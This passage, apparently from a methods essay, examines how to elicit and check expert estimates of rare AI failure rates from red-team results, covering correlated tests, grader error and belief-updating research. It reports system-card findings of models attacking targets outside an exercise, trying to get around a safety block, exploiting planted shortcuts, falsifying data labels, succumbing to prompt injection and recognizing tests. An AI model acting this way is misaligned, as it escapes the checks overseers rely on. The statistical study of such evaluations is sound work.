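To estimate a program's reliability, engineers select test cases with the probabilities those cases would have in real use. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, call this pattern of use the operational profile and intend their formulas mainly for tests drawn from it. Red-teamers look for failures instead, and developers' own benchmarks are often just as selective. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the frontier model's release in September, OpenAI explains that it built some of its safety benchmarks around cases its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates on them are "not representative of average production traffic".

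Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is an attack. An expert thinks that attacks succeed 1 time in 1,000 and that ordinary conversations fail 1 time in 100,000, so the failure rate over all public use is about 1 in 91,000. After seeing 1,000 attacks without a success, the expert lowers the estimate for attacks to 1 in 2,000, but the rate over all public use falls only to about 1 in 95,000. An analyst who thought the tests were a sample of public use would infer a prior of Beta(0.23, 20,981) from these two overall rates. That prior doesn't describe the expert's view of attacks or of ordinary conversations. Analysts must therefore tell experts where the tests came from and which population the estimate is for.

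Small differences in the population can change the failure rate a lot. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often it attacked targets outside the exercise. According to OpenAI, this happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. An expert who knew only that the model had faced "simulated cybersecurity challenges" could reasonably expect either rate.

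The scenario also has to specify what counts as one test. Failure rates per response, per conversation and per determined attacker are different numbers, and converting one into another usually requires assuming independence. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material the model reads. In one setting without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79%, and 200 would have made success practically certain. Under the same assumption, the 200-attempt figure implies a success rate of 0.8% per attempt, less than a twentieth of the reported 17.8%. Presumably some attacks work almost immediately and others hardly ever work.

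Jones and colleagues separate three measures of risk, all based on the probability that a given prompt produces a bad output. The first is the highest such probability among the prompts. The second is the share of prompts whose probability exceeds some threshold. The third is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each prompt once. If 1,000 prompts each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a bad output, the first measure is 0.1%, the second is zero for any threshold above 0.1%, and the third is 63%. An expert asked only about "the risk" might have any of the three in mind.

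Another problem is that testers learn from failed attempts and change their approach, so a tester's tenth attempt is not drawn from the same population as the first. One remedy is to count testers instead of attempts. If 50 testers with similar skills each spent two days on the model and none succeeded, the analyst can estimate the probability that the next such tester will succeed. What each tester learned no longer matters, provided they did not share it. But the sample size is now only 50, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate per tester is about 6%, even if the testers made 100,000 attempts between them.

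The model may also change during testing. Developers train against attacks that worked before, and a model that resists those may still be vulnerable to new ones. In its tests of known jailbreaks, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker model it had not used to produce training data. A scenario should specify whether the developer trained on the attacks and whether anyone changed the model between tests.

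### What 10,000 repeated tests are worth

Testers often sample the same prompt many times, because a model's output varies. Suppose the red team runs 10,000 tests without a failure, made up of 100 prompts sampled 100 times each. The answers to a single prompt tend to succeed or fail together, and their correlation measures how strongly. At 0 they are independent, and at 1 all 100 answers have the same outcome. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the number of independent tests that would estimate the rate equally precisely. For n tests in groups of m with correlation ρ, it is

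n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 10,000 tests are worth about 198.

Take the expert with the Beta(1, 999) prior, who starts at 1 in 1,000. If they allow for the repetition, their estimate after this clean run is 1 in 1,198, or about 1 in 1,200. An analyst who counts 10,000 independent tests uses the straight-line formula and gets

a = 10,000 / (1,198 − 1,000) ≈ 50.5

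The inferred prior then has a strength of about 50,500 tests instead of 1,000, even though the expert reasoned correctly and the analyst made no arithmetic mistake. It puts 90% of its probability on failure rates between about 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 800, a far narrower range than the expert's real prior covers.

The formula measures how precisely the tests estimate a failure rate, but the strength of the evidence from a clean run also depends on how the failures are spread among prompts. Suppose most prompts never produce a failure and a few vulnerable ones produce it half the time, which also gives a correlation of about 0.5. A hundred samples of a vulnerable prompt would almost certainly include a failure, so the run amounts to checking 100 prompts for vulnerability. The overall failure rate is half the share of vulnerable prompts, so these 100 checks are equivalent to about 200 ordinary tests,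 close to the formula's answer. If the prompts' failure rates instead followed a beta distribution with the same correlation, the clean run would be equivalent to about 520 ordinary tests. The expert should then say about 1 in 1,500, and the analyst's prior would be 19 times too strong instead of 50.

Failures in repeated tests are just as easy to misread. Suppose the 10,000 tests produced 50 failures. If the tests were independent, the expert's estimate of the failure rate would rise to 1 in 216. If all 50 failures came from one of the 100 prompts, and vulnerable prompts fail half the time, the estimate should rise only to about 1 in 600.

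The scenario must give the number of different prompts, the number of samples of each and how the failures were distributed. Few experts or analysts know how correlated the answers are, so it may be more practical to also ask the expert how many independent, randomly chosen uses would be as informative as the test run. The analyst can then use that number to fit the prior. This is the same kind of judgment as in Winkler's method of equivalent prior samples, but applied to the data instead of the prior. It may be hard to make well, but an expert who isn't asked for it still has to make it in order to answer, and the analyst never finds out what it was.

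### Graders' mistakes and models that recognize tests

A person or program has to judge whether each output is a failure. If a grader catches 70% of failures and never raises a false alarm, a clean run of 10,000 tests provides about as much evidence as a clean run of 7,000 with a perfect grader. False alarms make the failure rate look higher than it is. OpenAI reran 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment, and an automated monitor flagged 34 of the results for serious misaligned behavior, such as deleting data without approval. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 harmless results would produce about 27 false flags across that many tasks. Experts' conclusions from the 34 flags will therefore depend heavily on how much they trust the monitor.

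A known false-alarm rate can make a perfect score suspicious. If a grader wrongly flags 1 harmless output in 1,000, then 10,000 tests of a flawless model should still produce about 10 flags. The chance of no flags is about 1 in 22,000, so the most likely explanation for a perfect score is that somebody changed the grader or that it stopped working. A scenario needs to give the grader's false-alarm and miss rates, or at least state that people reviewed the outputs and how many known failures those reviewers caught in a trial.

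A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring about the comparison between the two models, but less so about Astra's absolute rate.

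The safety lab Apollo Research found much more awareness of being tested when it tested Astra, in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given this awareness and the short time it had for testing. In the simplest case, if a model recognizes half of its tests and always behaves well in those, 10,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as the 5,000 it didn't recognize. But a model may recognize a test without saying so, and the tests it doesn't recognize may not resemble real use. The scenario should give the share of tests in which the model showed awareness, how the testers detected it, and the results for the remaining tests.

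A scenario that covered all this for ordinary public use might read as follows:

*The testers chose 2,000 conversations at random from last month's public use and ran the release version of the model once on each. The developer had not trained on these conversations. Two people reviewed each response, and in a trial such pairs caught 95% of known failures. The model's reasoning mentioned a test in 3% of the conversations. The reviewers found no failures. What is the probability that a conversation chosen at random from next month's public use will end in a failure?*

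Reading eight of these descriptions would be tedious, so the analyst can describe the testing once and then vary only the numbers of conversations and failures. If an expert still doubts the description, it is better to record the doubt than to argue with it, because such doubts lead to the next problem, which arises when the hypothetical result is a very long run of conversations without a failure.

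### When a clean run stops being reassuring

Under the assumptions of the previous section, a coherent expert's estimate never rises as a clean run gets longer. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show what can happen when the expert is not sure that the tests are independent. They add one parameter, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. A clean run of n tests then has probability

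(1 − θ) × [1 − (1 − λ)θ/(1 − θ)]^(n−1)

If λ equals θ, a failure makes the next one no more likely, and the formula reduces to (1 − θ)^n. If λ is 1, all the tests have the same outcome, and the probability of passing them all is 1 − θ, however many there are. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests.

Salako and Zhao considered three assessors of a nuclear power plant's safety system, who wanted a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. The assessors' beta priors gave this a probability between 60% and 83%, and each assessor allowed a 5% chance that the tests were positively correlated. Salako and Zhao calculated the lowest confidence in meeting the target that was consistent with these beliefs. In all three cases, this confidence rose at first as the number of tests without a failure grew, then fell towards zero. They prove that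 it eventually falls towards zero with any continuous prior, if the assessor gives positive correlation any probability. Adding an equal chance of negative correlation made no visible difference.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose an expert's beliefs before testing are these:

- a 75% chance that the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the tests are independent
- a 20% chance that the rate is 1 in 10,000 and the tests are independent
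- a 5% chance that the rate is 1 in 10,000 and the tests are perfectly correlated, perhaps because they all miss the same weakness

Bayes' rule then gives the following results.

| Clean tests | Confidence in the lower rate | Estimated rate in public use | Chance that the next test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| 10,000 | 85% | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 36,000 | 90% | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
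| 100,000 | 85% | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 118,000 |
| 300,000 | 43% | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 234,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 147 million |

The first 36,000 tests mostly count against a high failure rate with independent tests. After that, even the lower rate starts to look improbable, because a model that fails once in 100,000 uses should have failed by now. As the clean run gets longer, the only explanation that never becomes less likely is that the tests can't detect the weakness.

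The last two columns differ because they measure different quantities. The chance that the next test fails keeps falling, as the averaging rule in the previous section requires, but the estimated failure rate in public use falls and then rises. An analyst who asked about public use and assumed independent tests would call this expert incoherent, even though the expert had updated correctly. Someone whose estimate rises after a very long clean run may also simply be confused, and the analyst can only find out by asking why it rose.

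The expert could have avoided this conclusion if they thought the system might have no faults. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, an assessor who is 70% confident that the system has no faults never loses confidence as the run of tests without failures grows. With a 5% chance of positive correlation, the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs would level off at about 93%. But Salako and Zhao consider perfection plausible only for simple systems such as reactor protection software. They rule it out for autonomous vehicles because the software relies on machine learning, and a large language model seems closer to that case.

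If an assessor has ruled out the possibility that a system is perfect, very slight doubts about whether the tests are independent can greatly weaken the evidence from clean results. In one example, after 100,000 clean tests, the 99% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.7 in 100,000 if the tests are certain to be independent, but 1 in 10 if there is a 0.35% chance that they are positively correlated. These bounds are worst cases, and an expert with good reasons to trust the tests could reasonably be much more confident. The result shows that an expert can coherently refuse to be reassured by a million clean tests, but not that every expert should.

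A few failures can make later passes more informative. If a test run contains both passes and failures, the tests cannot be perfectly correlated, so many later passes are again evidence of a low failure rate. Salako and Zhao found that confidence could then approach certainty, although each failure greatly increased the number of tests needed. Failures by another model can provide a red team with some of the same evidence. If an older model fails a set of tests and the new one passes, the tests are not all too easy and the grader can detect failures. The new model might still have passed because it is better at recognizing tests.

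### Attempts, failures and zeros in a system card

The GPT-6 Astra system card contains several comparisons of this kind. One test measured how often a model tried to get around a block after a second model had stopped an action as unsafe. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs and Astra never did. In another test, OpenAI planted an unauthorized shortcut in very difficult cybersecurity tasks. Sol made a substantial attempt to exploit it 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. Sol's failures make Astra's zeros more informative because they show that the tests can detect the behavior.

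OpenAI nevertheless warns that the second zero is limited evidence about other tasks, because the test involved only two planted services in unusually hard challenges. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a more general warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Some results come with full counts. The last column below gives the 95% upper bound assuming the tests were independent, which they may not have been.

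| Tests of GPT-6 Astra | Failures | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated internal coding tasks, serious flags | 34 of 54,218 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,200 |
| The same tasks, flags at the highest severity | 0 of 54,218 | 0 | 1 in 18,000 |
| Apollo: false data labels, baseline | 17 of 10,000 | 1 in 590 | 1 in 390 |
| Apollo: false data labels, harms explained | 0 of 20,000 | 0 | 1 in 6,700 |
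| UK institute: attacks outside the exercise, access ruled out | 2 of 500 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 80 |

The coding tasks come closest to a sample of real use, but the users were OpenAI's staff rather than the public, and another model simulated the software tools' responses. A judge model asked to pick the original run from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

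Apollo's two rows show the problem with pooling results from different prompts. Its task concerned research into the welfare of AI models, and only the second set of prompts explained the harm that inaccurate labels would cause. Pooling the two sets gives 17 failures in 30,000 tests, or about 1 in 1,800, but that rate applies only to the mix of prompts Apollo happened to run, not to either set alone.

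A measured failure rate of zero also depends on the test settings. In tests of realistic office work, Astra caused service disruptions in 0.3% of cases when it had a policy telling it when to ask for the user's approval, and in 0.0% without that policy. The difference could easily be due to chance, but an expert who saw only the 0.0% figure might have concluded that Astra never caused disruptions.

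Prompt injection results use yet another unit, the chance that a model gives way at least once in a given number of attempts. On 1,810 attacks curated by the security company Gray Swan, Astra's estimated chance of giving way at least once in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. OpenAI also plots the rates for 1 and 10 attempts, which is helpful because the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show that converting a rate from one number of attempts to another can give a badly wrong answer. Elicitation could use results like these directly as scenarios, as long as the expert is asked about the same unit.

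### Estimating rates too low to count

Waiting for failures is slow when the rate is 1 in 100,000, and researchers have been developing faster ways to estimate such rates. These methods matter to elicitation mainly because they could provide known answers to check experts' judgments against.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test set to the riskiest in a much larger deployment. They measure each prompt's probability p of producing the bad output, even when p is so low that the output would almost never appear in a single response. They convert the ten highest values to −ln(−ln p). On this scale, the extreme values should lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. Extending the line from the riskiest prompt in 1,000 gives a forecast for the riskiest in 100,000.

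Forecasts of the highest probability among up to 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. The deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets and drew on the same population of prompts. The method cannot forecast the effects of attackers who adapt or users who start doing new things.

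Most of the other methods estimate the failure rate for a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample from an altered model that fails more often, then weight each failure by how likely the original model was to produce the same text. For most of the harmful requests they tried, 1,000 of these samples gave nearly the same estimate as 10,000 samples from the original model.

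Safety training changes a model's probabilities in a particular direction. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, push the model in the opposite direction until it fails often enough to measure, then use the probabilities of those failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls on the way back to the trained model. Their running example is an insecure way of comparing secret tokens in code, which typically never appeared in 2,000 ordinary samples. With 1,024 graded samples for each measurement, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count, at rates as low as a few in 100,000.

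Among the exceptions, one estimate was about an eighth of the direct count and another was five times too high. Importance sampling on the same samples did worse in some cases, once giving about 1/80 of the direct count, because the amplified model never wrote the kinds of failing program that the real one did. The method also needs the full token probabilities of the model before and after training, and the reported tests covered only one 8-billion-parameter model writing short pieces of code.

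In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare outputs without changing the model. At intervals during generation, they sort the unfinished responses into groups, copy those in rare groups and drop some from common ones. Each response has a weight that keeps the total probability correct, so the estimate is right on average however they choose the groups. They tested this on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic continuation of one prompt about 1 time in 80,000. Over 40 repetitions of 14,336 samples each, the average estimate from one version of the method was within 1% of the reference value.

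That 1% overstates the method's precision. The individual estimates had a standard deviation of 2.07 in 100,000, larger than the rate itself, and the method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Its clearest advantage was that it returned an estimate of zero only 5.9% of the time, while ordinary sampling with the same budget would do so about 84% of the time. The reference value was also uncertain, since it was based on about 13 failures in a million samples.

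Liu and colleagues also tested broadening the definition of failure after sampling. For another story prompt, lowering the toxicity threshold raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Their method estimated the new rate from the old samples with errors of about 1% to 14%, but two methods that had targeted the original definition during sampling gave estimates about 60% too low. A prior elicited for the narrow definition would also need revising, but reweighting can't do this, so the analyst would have to ask the expert again.

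In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate even lower rates, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, for very small models with one, two or four layers. They break a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event might become six successive steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The "failure" is only that the model ranks a particular token highest, which is very different from a harmful conversation.

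### Scoring experts against known rates

An analyst could show experts the first 1,000 results for a prompt, ask them to estimate its failure rate, and compare their estimates with the rate measured from far more samples. A single comparison would prove little, because an expert who says 1 in 2,000 may have reasoned well even if the measured rate is 1 in 20,000. Over 40 or 50 prompts, though, an expert whose estimates were consistently five times too high would stand out. The exercise could also show whether errors come from the prior or from the updating, which coherent answers alone can't show. If experts have to learn beforehand how the rates vary among the prompts, the analyst knows what their prior should be, and any remaining error must come from the updating.

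Squared differences between logarithms are a sensible way to fit a prior to an expert's answers, but a poor way to reward an expert for estimating an unknown rate. Suppose an expert thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The mean is about 1 in 1,980, which is the figure the prior-from-posteriors method needs. But the expert would get the best expected score on the logarithmic scale by reporting 1 in 10,000, about a fifth of the mean.

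A score is called proper if people do best on average by reporting the mean they actually believe. Parulekar and Liu propose a proper one for rare events that also stays finite when the estimate is zero. For a true rate q and an estimate p, it is

∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero finite, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. When α is above 1.5, underestimates receive the larger penalty. The choice of α can change which estimates score best. In the paper's comparison of two estimation methods, the less biased method usually did better when the penalties were about equal, but a method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more. An analyst scoring experts should therefore choose α before seeing any answers, because a later choice may unintentionally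 favor cautious experts over accurate ones, or the reverse.

The known failure rates come mostly from small open models answering fixed prompts, but the experts' real task is to judge a frontier model in public use, and someone who does well on the small models could still do badly on that task. The low rates are also imprecise, because the direct counts that Reichherzer and colleagues used contained as few as five failures, which leaves the true rate uncertain by a factor of two or three. That is accurate enough to identify an expert who is wrong by a factor of 50, and to measure whether experts revise their estimates enough after seeing 1,000 tests without a failure.

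## How people judge evidence they have not yet seen

The prior-from-posteriors method relies on experts to do Bayesian updating in their heads, so its accuracy depends on how well they update, especially on evidence they have only imagined. If they habitually move their estimates too little, the analyst will infer a stronger prior than they hold. If the shortfall is uniform, the analyst cannot detect the error from their answers.

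### Conservatism

Psychologists have studied how people update their beliefs since the 1960s, often with bags of colored poker chips. The experimenter shows people what two bags contain, picks one at random, draws a chip and asks how likely it is that the chip came from each bag. Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, reported that people had been conservative in all the laboratory studies, meaning they revised their probabilities less than Bayes' rule requires. Economists now usually call this underinference.

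Edwards, a psychologist doing research for the US Air Force, wanted to work around people's trouble combining evidence. In one experiment, people judged the odds of various wars breaking out from many items of information. Some participants estimated only how strongly each item favored one hypothesis over another, and a computer multiplied their estimates together. Others updated the odds themselves. On a logarithmic scale, the second group's final odds moved only about 42% as far as the computer's.

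Nobody knew the right odds in that experiment, so the computer's might have been too extreme. But in a smaller experiment with known answers, the computer's odds were roughly right and far better than the ones people had updated themselves. Edwards also describes a study of nurses who assessed patients after surgery. Multiplying together the nurses' own judgments of the separate signs and symptoms gave considerably more extreme odds than the nurses stated.

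Edwards concluded that people should judge the individual pieces of evidence and leave the combining to a computer. The prior-from-posteriors method asks people to do the combining. If n independent tests produce no failures, the likelihood is simply (1 − θ)^n, so a computer can update a prior with little human input. This is an argument for conventional elicitation, as in the MYPAN trial, where experts stated a prior and software updated it. But experts are also bad at stating how uncertain they are, which was the reason for inferring the prior instead. The early experiments do not settle whether people are worse at stating their uncertainty or at combining evidence.

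### Seen and imagined evidence

Most research on belief updating concerns evidence that people have already seen. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) tested whether people update as well on evidence they have to imagine. The 450 participants were members of the British public who passed a test on the instructions. Each saw the numbers of blue and orange balls in two bags. A computer chose a bag by a virtual coin flip and drew one ball, and the participant estimated the probability that the computer had chosen each bag. There were ten rounds with different mixtures of balls, and more accurate answers raised the chance of a £2 bonus.

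The researchers assigned 150 people to each of three conditions. In the first, participants answered after seeing the ball. In the second, they answered before seeing it, supposing it was blue (or, in some rounds, orange). In the third, they also answered before seeing it, but for both colors, side by side on one screen. Bayes' rule requires the same answers in all three conditions.

| Condition | Average error (percentage points) | Responsiveness, α | Contradictory pairs of answers |
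|---|---|---|---|
| Ball seen | 7.2 | 0.76 | 6% |
| Both colors imagined | 9.6 | 0.70 | 8% |
| One color imagined | 11.2 | 0.63 | 14% |

The error is the distance between the participant's probability and the correct one. Responsiveness comes from a standard model in which, for two equally likely bags,

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^α

An α of 1 matches Bayes' rule, and a lower α means underinference. Suppose bags A and B are equally likely to be chosen, and a blue ball is four times as likely to be drawn from A as from B. If a blue ball is drawn, the correct probability of A is 80%. A person with an α of 0.76 would put it at 74%, and a person with an α of 0.63 at 71%.

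Imagining a single color therefore made people less accurate and less responsive. Imagining both colors also increased the average error, but the difference between α values of 0.70 and 0.76 could easily be due to chance.

Before collecting the data, Aina and colleagues asked 38 academic economists how imagining both colors would compare with seeing the ball. Twenty-three expected no difference in accuracy, 14 expected imagining to improve it, and only one correctly expected imagining to reduce it.

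Imagining both colors caused no detectable harm when the colors were equally informative, but it was as harmful as imagining one when they were not. If 70% of the balls in bag A are blue and 70% of those in bag B are orange, each color is equally strong evidence for its own bag, so someone who has worked out one answer also has the other. If instead 30% of A's balls and 95% of B's are blue, a blue ball favors B by about 3 to 1, while an orange one favors A by 14 to 1. In about 14% of such unequal cases, participants gave answers that would have been right only if the colors had been equally informative. These answers accounted for the whole increase in error as the colors became more unequal in how informative they were.

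The last column of the table shows how often people said that both colors would raise the probability of the same bag, or that both would lower it. Such answers break the averaging rule, so no prior is consistent with them. People who imagined both colors contradicted themselves about as rarely as people who saw the ball, but their answers were less accurate. In the prior-from-posteriors method, showing experts all the scenarios together may therefore make their answers more coherent without making them accurate.

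The payments may explain a little of why participants who imagined only one color answered less accurately. If the ball turned out to be the other color, they received a fixed £1 regardless of their answer, so they had less reason to think hard. But they took slightly longer over each answer than participants who saw the ball, 31 seconds against 27. Participants who imagined both colors knew that one of their two answers would count, and they still made larger errors than those who saw the ball.

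### Weak and strong evidence

People do not always underinfer. In 2019 the economist Daniel Benjamin reviewed the experimental literature and called underinference "by far the dominant direction of bias". For problems with two equally likely bags and equally informative colors, he estimated an α of 0.86, the same value Aina and colleagues found for such problems when people saw the ball. But Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler noticed in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2023) that none of the more than 500 experimental treatments of this general kind listed in Benjamin's review had used evidence weaker than a 60:40 split, a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

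Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 people similar problems with decks of cards, in which the likelihood ratio ranged from about 1.02 to 20. People changed their estimates too little after strong evidence, as in earlier studies, but too much after weak evidence. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came at a split of about 64:36, or a likelihood ratio of 1.8. People treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. They were not simply reluctant to answer "50%", because 69 of the 72 who drew a card from evenly split decks gave that answer.

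If S is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the curve that fits their results is

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people have only a vague sense of how strong evidence is, so they adjust their estimate of its strength towards a typical value. They also found the pattern in the prices of sports bets and stock-index options, where the stakes are higher and many traders are experienced. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was only weakly informative, and often too little near the end. But market prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, and nobody knows exactly how informative each piece of news was.

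Their participants saw the cards before answering, and Aina and colleagues deliberately left weak evidence out of their experiment. So neither study measured how people respond to weak evidence they only imagine, such as a short run of tests without failures described in a questionnaire.

### Professionals and hypothetical studies

The most relevant experiment on professionals comes from development economics. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank or at workshops the banks ran. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were split about evenly between researchers and practitioners such as aid-agency staff.

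Respondents first imagined a program meant to raise school enrollment from 90% and assigned probabilities to its possible effects. They then imagined the results of two further studies, including a result two percentage points above or below what they had expected, with a wide confidence interval, a narrow one or none. They then gave new probabilities for the program's effects.

Vivalt and Coville measured how far each respondent's average moved towards the new results, with 0 meaning no movement and 1 meaning all the way. People moved 0.17 further after good news than after bad news, and their odds of moving more than halfway were roughly twice as high. The typical respondent acted as if the results were 0.23 percentage points better than they were, and the typical policymaker as if they were 0.52 points better.

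Respondents also paid too little attention to confidence intervals. Relative to what Bayes' rule required, they moved about 0.12 further when the intervals were wide than when they were narrow. Both effects depend on which answers the analysis includes. The good-news effect shrinks to 0.08 if only movements between 0 and 1 count, and the confidence-interval effect falls to 0.07 if a somewhat wider range counts. In each case, the smaller effect could be due to chance.

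That choice matters because only 55% of the movements lay between 0 and 1. In the rest, the respondent moved away from the new results or overshot them, and neither is possible under the normal model behind the Walk 'n Watch pilot. Some of these answers may come from clumsy use of the on-screen sliders or from reading a trend into the two studies, but the respondents were professionals with an interest in evidence.

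Vivalt and Coville used the biases they had measured to simulate someone who reads six new studies. After reading them, this person would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, while a Bayesian with the same prior would expect 4.1. The person's 95% interval would also be 31% too narrow. So these respondents would become overconfident by trusting imprecise results too much, whereas Aina's participants mostly gave their evidence too little weight.

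In a follow-up, online workers bid tokens for the results of studies with different levels of precision. A Bayesian with the same priors would have bid about 40 tokens for the most precise study and 5 for the least. The workers bid 22 and 17 when they saw confidence intervals, and 26 and 15 when they saw equivalent sample sizes. Sample sizes seem to be the better format, and scenarios for a red-team questionnaire already include the number of tests. But even with sample sizes, the workers' bids fell by less than half between the most and least precise studies, while a Bayesian's would have fallen by seven-eighths.

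### Predictions for rare failures

Nobody appears to have tested whether these biases affect estimates of AI failure rates, so everything that follows is extrapolation.

Suppose an expert with a Beta(1, 999) prior responds to every imagined result with an α of 0.63, counting each test as 0.63 of a test. The inferred prior is then Beta(1.59, 1,586), which fits the answers perfectly but is about 1.6 times too strong. If the same expert responds to real results with an α of 0.76, the litmus test of Ouyang and colleagues could in principle expose the difference. After 10,000 real tests with no failures, the inferred prior gives a failure rate of 1 in 7,300, while the expert would believe 1 in 8,600. But people who round their answers would probably accept either figure. Correctly updating the expert's actual prior would give 1 in 11,000, a figure that would not come up in the litmus test.

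An error of this size is tolerable for many purposes, since two experts' priors can easily differ in strength by a factor of 100. Uneven responses could be a more serious problem.

A failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. One failure favors the higher rate by 10 to 1, while one pass favors the lower rate by only 1.0009 to 1. If the expert treated each clean run as a single piece of evidence, the curve from Augenblick and colleagues would distort various results as follows.

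| Result | Correct likelihood ratio | Perceived likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 clean tests | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 clean tests | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 3,000 clean tests | 14.9 | 6.5 |
| The first test fails | 10 | 5.3 |

The expert would overreact to short clean runs and underreact to a failure. The expert would also underreact to a long clean run, because its tests together are strong evidence even though each one is weak. For these two rates, the expert would switch from overreacting to underreacting at about 650 tests. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people who saw three cards at once gave too little weight to the number of cards, which suggests that experts might underreact to long runs even more.

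This would affect the inferred prior. Suppose the expert with the Beta(1, 999) prior counts each test as 1.5 tests in a run of 100, 0.9 in a run of 1,000 and 0.5 in a run of 10,000. Their estimated failure rate would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,150, 1 in 1,900 and 1 in 6,000 respectively. Taken separately, these estimates imply prior strengths of 667, 1,111 and 2,000 tests.

No beta prior fits all four answers exactly, so the unevenness shows up as incoherence. But the best-fitting prior, with a strength of about 2,080, typically comes within 10% of the answers, an error no larger than rounding produced in the earlier example with eight answers. An analyst who looked only at the log RMSD would accept a prior twice as strong as the real one. A better warning sign is an inferred strength that keeps rising with the length of the clean run. Someone who thinks the developer either fixed or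 missed a particular weakness can also show this pattern, so the analyst would still need to ask about a failure after a long clean run to tell the two explanations apart.

Seeing the scenarios side by side may not help experts much, because one failure should move an estimate far more than one pass. Suppose an expert starts at 1 in 1,000 and would halve that estimate after 1,000 clean tests. Under any beta prior, the estimate should stay at 1 in 1,000 if one of the 1,000 tests fails. The expert may double it instead, treating the two results as equal and opposite.

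Other evidence suggests that experts would overreact to failures instead. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, found that people underreacted as usual when there were two equally likely bags. Most people overreacted when there were three, and the overreaction grew as the number rose to 11. When one bag was more likely from the start, people overreacted to surprising evidence and underreacted to evidence they expected. Ba and colleagues suggest that people focus on the possibility that best matches what they have just seen and neglect the others.

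This research predicts that an expert will overreact to a failure, both because a failure rate can take many values and because an expert who thinks failures are rare will find one surprising. The curve for strong evidence instead predicts underreaction. The two errors would push the inferred prior in opposite directions. With a Beta(1, 999) prior, a failure on the first test should raise the estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. An expert who gave the failure 0.72 of its proper weight, as in the table, would say about 1 in 580, and the analyst would infer a prior strength of about 1,390 tests. An expert who gave it 1.5 times its proper weight would say 1 in 400, which implies a strength of about 670.

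The developer's staff might give a clean run too much weight because it is good news for them, as Vivalt and Coville's respondents did with encouraging studies. An outside red-teamer whose job is to find failures might have the opposite bias.

### The wording of the question

The direction of the error can also depend on what the analyst asks for. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) told 279 people about firms that were either good or bad, with average monthly growth of 100 or 0. After seeing one month's growth, participants either gave the probability that the firm was good or forecast the next month's growth. The correct number was the same for both questions, on average 23 points from the starting estimate. People moved too little when judging the firm (14 points) and too much when forecasting (33 points).

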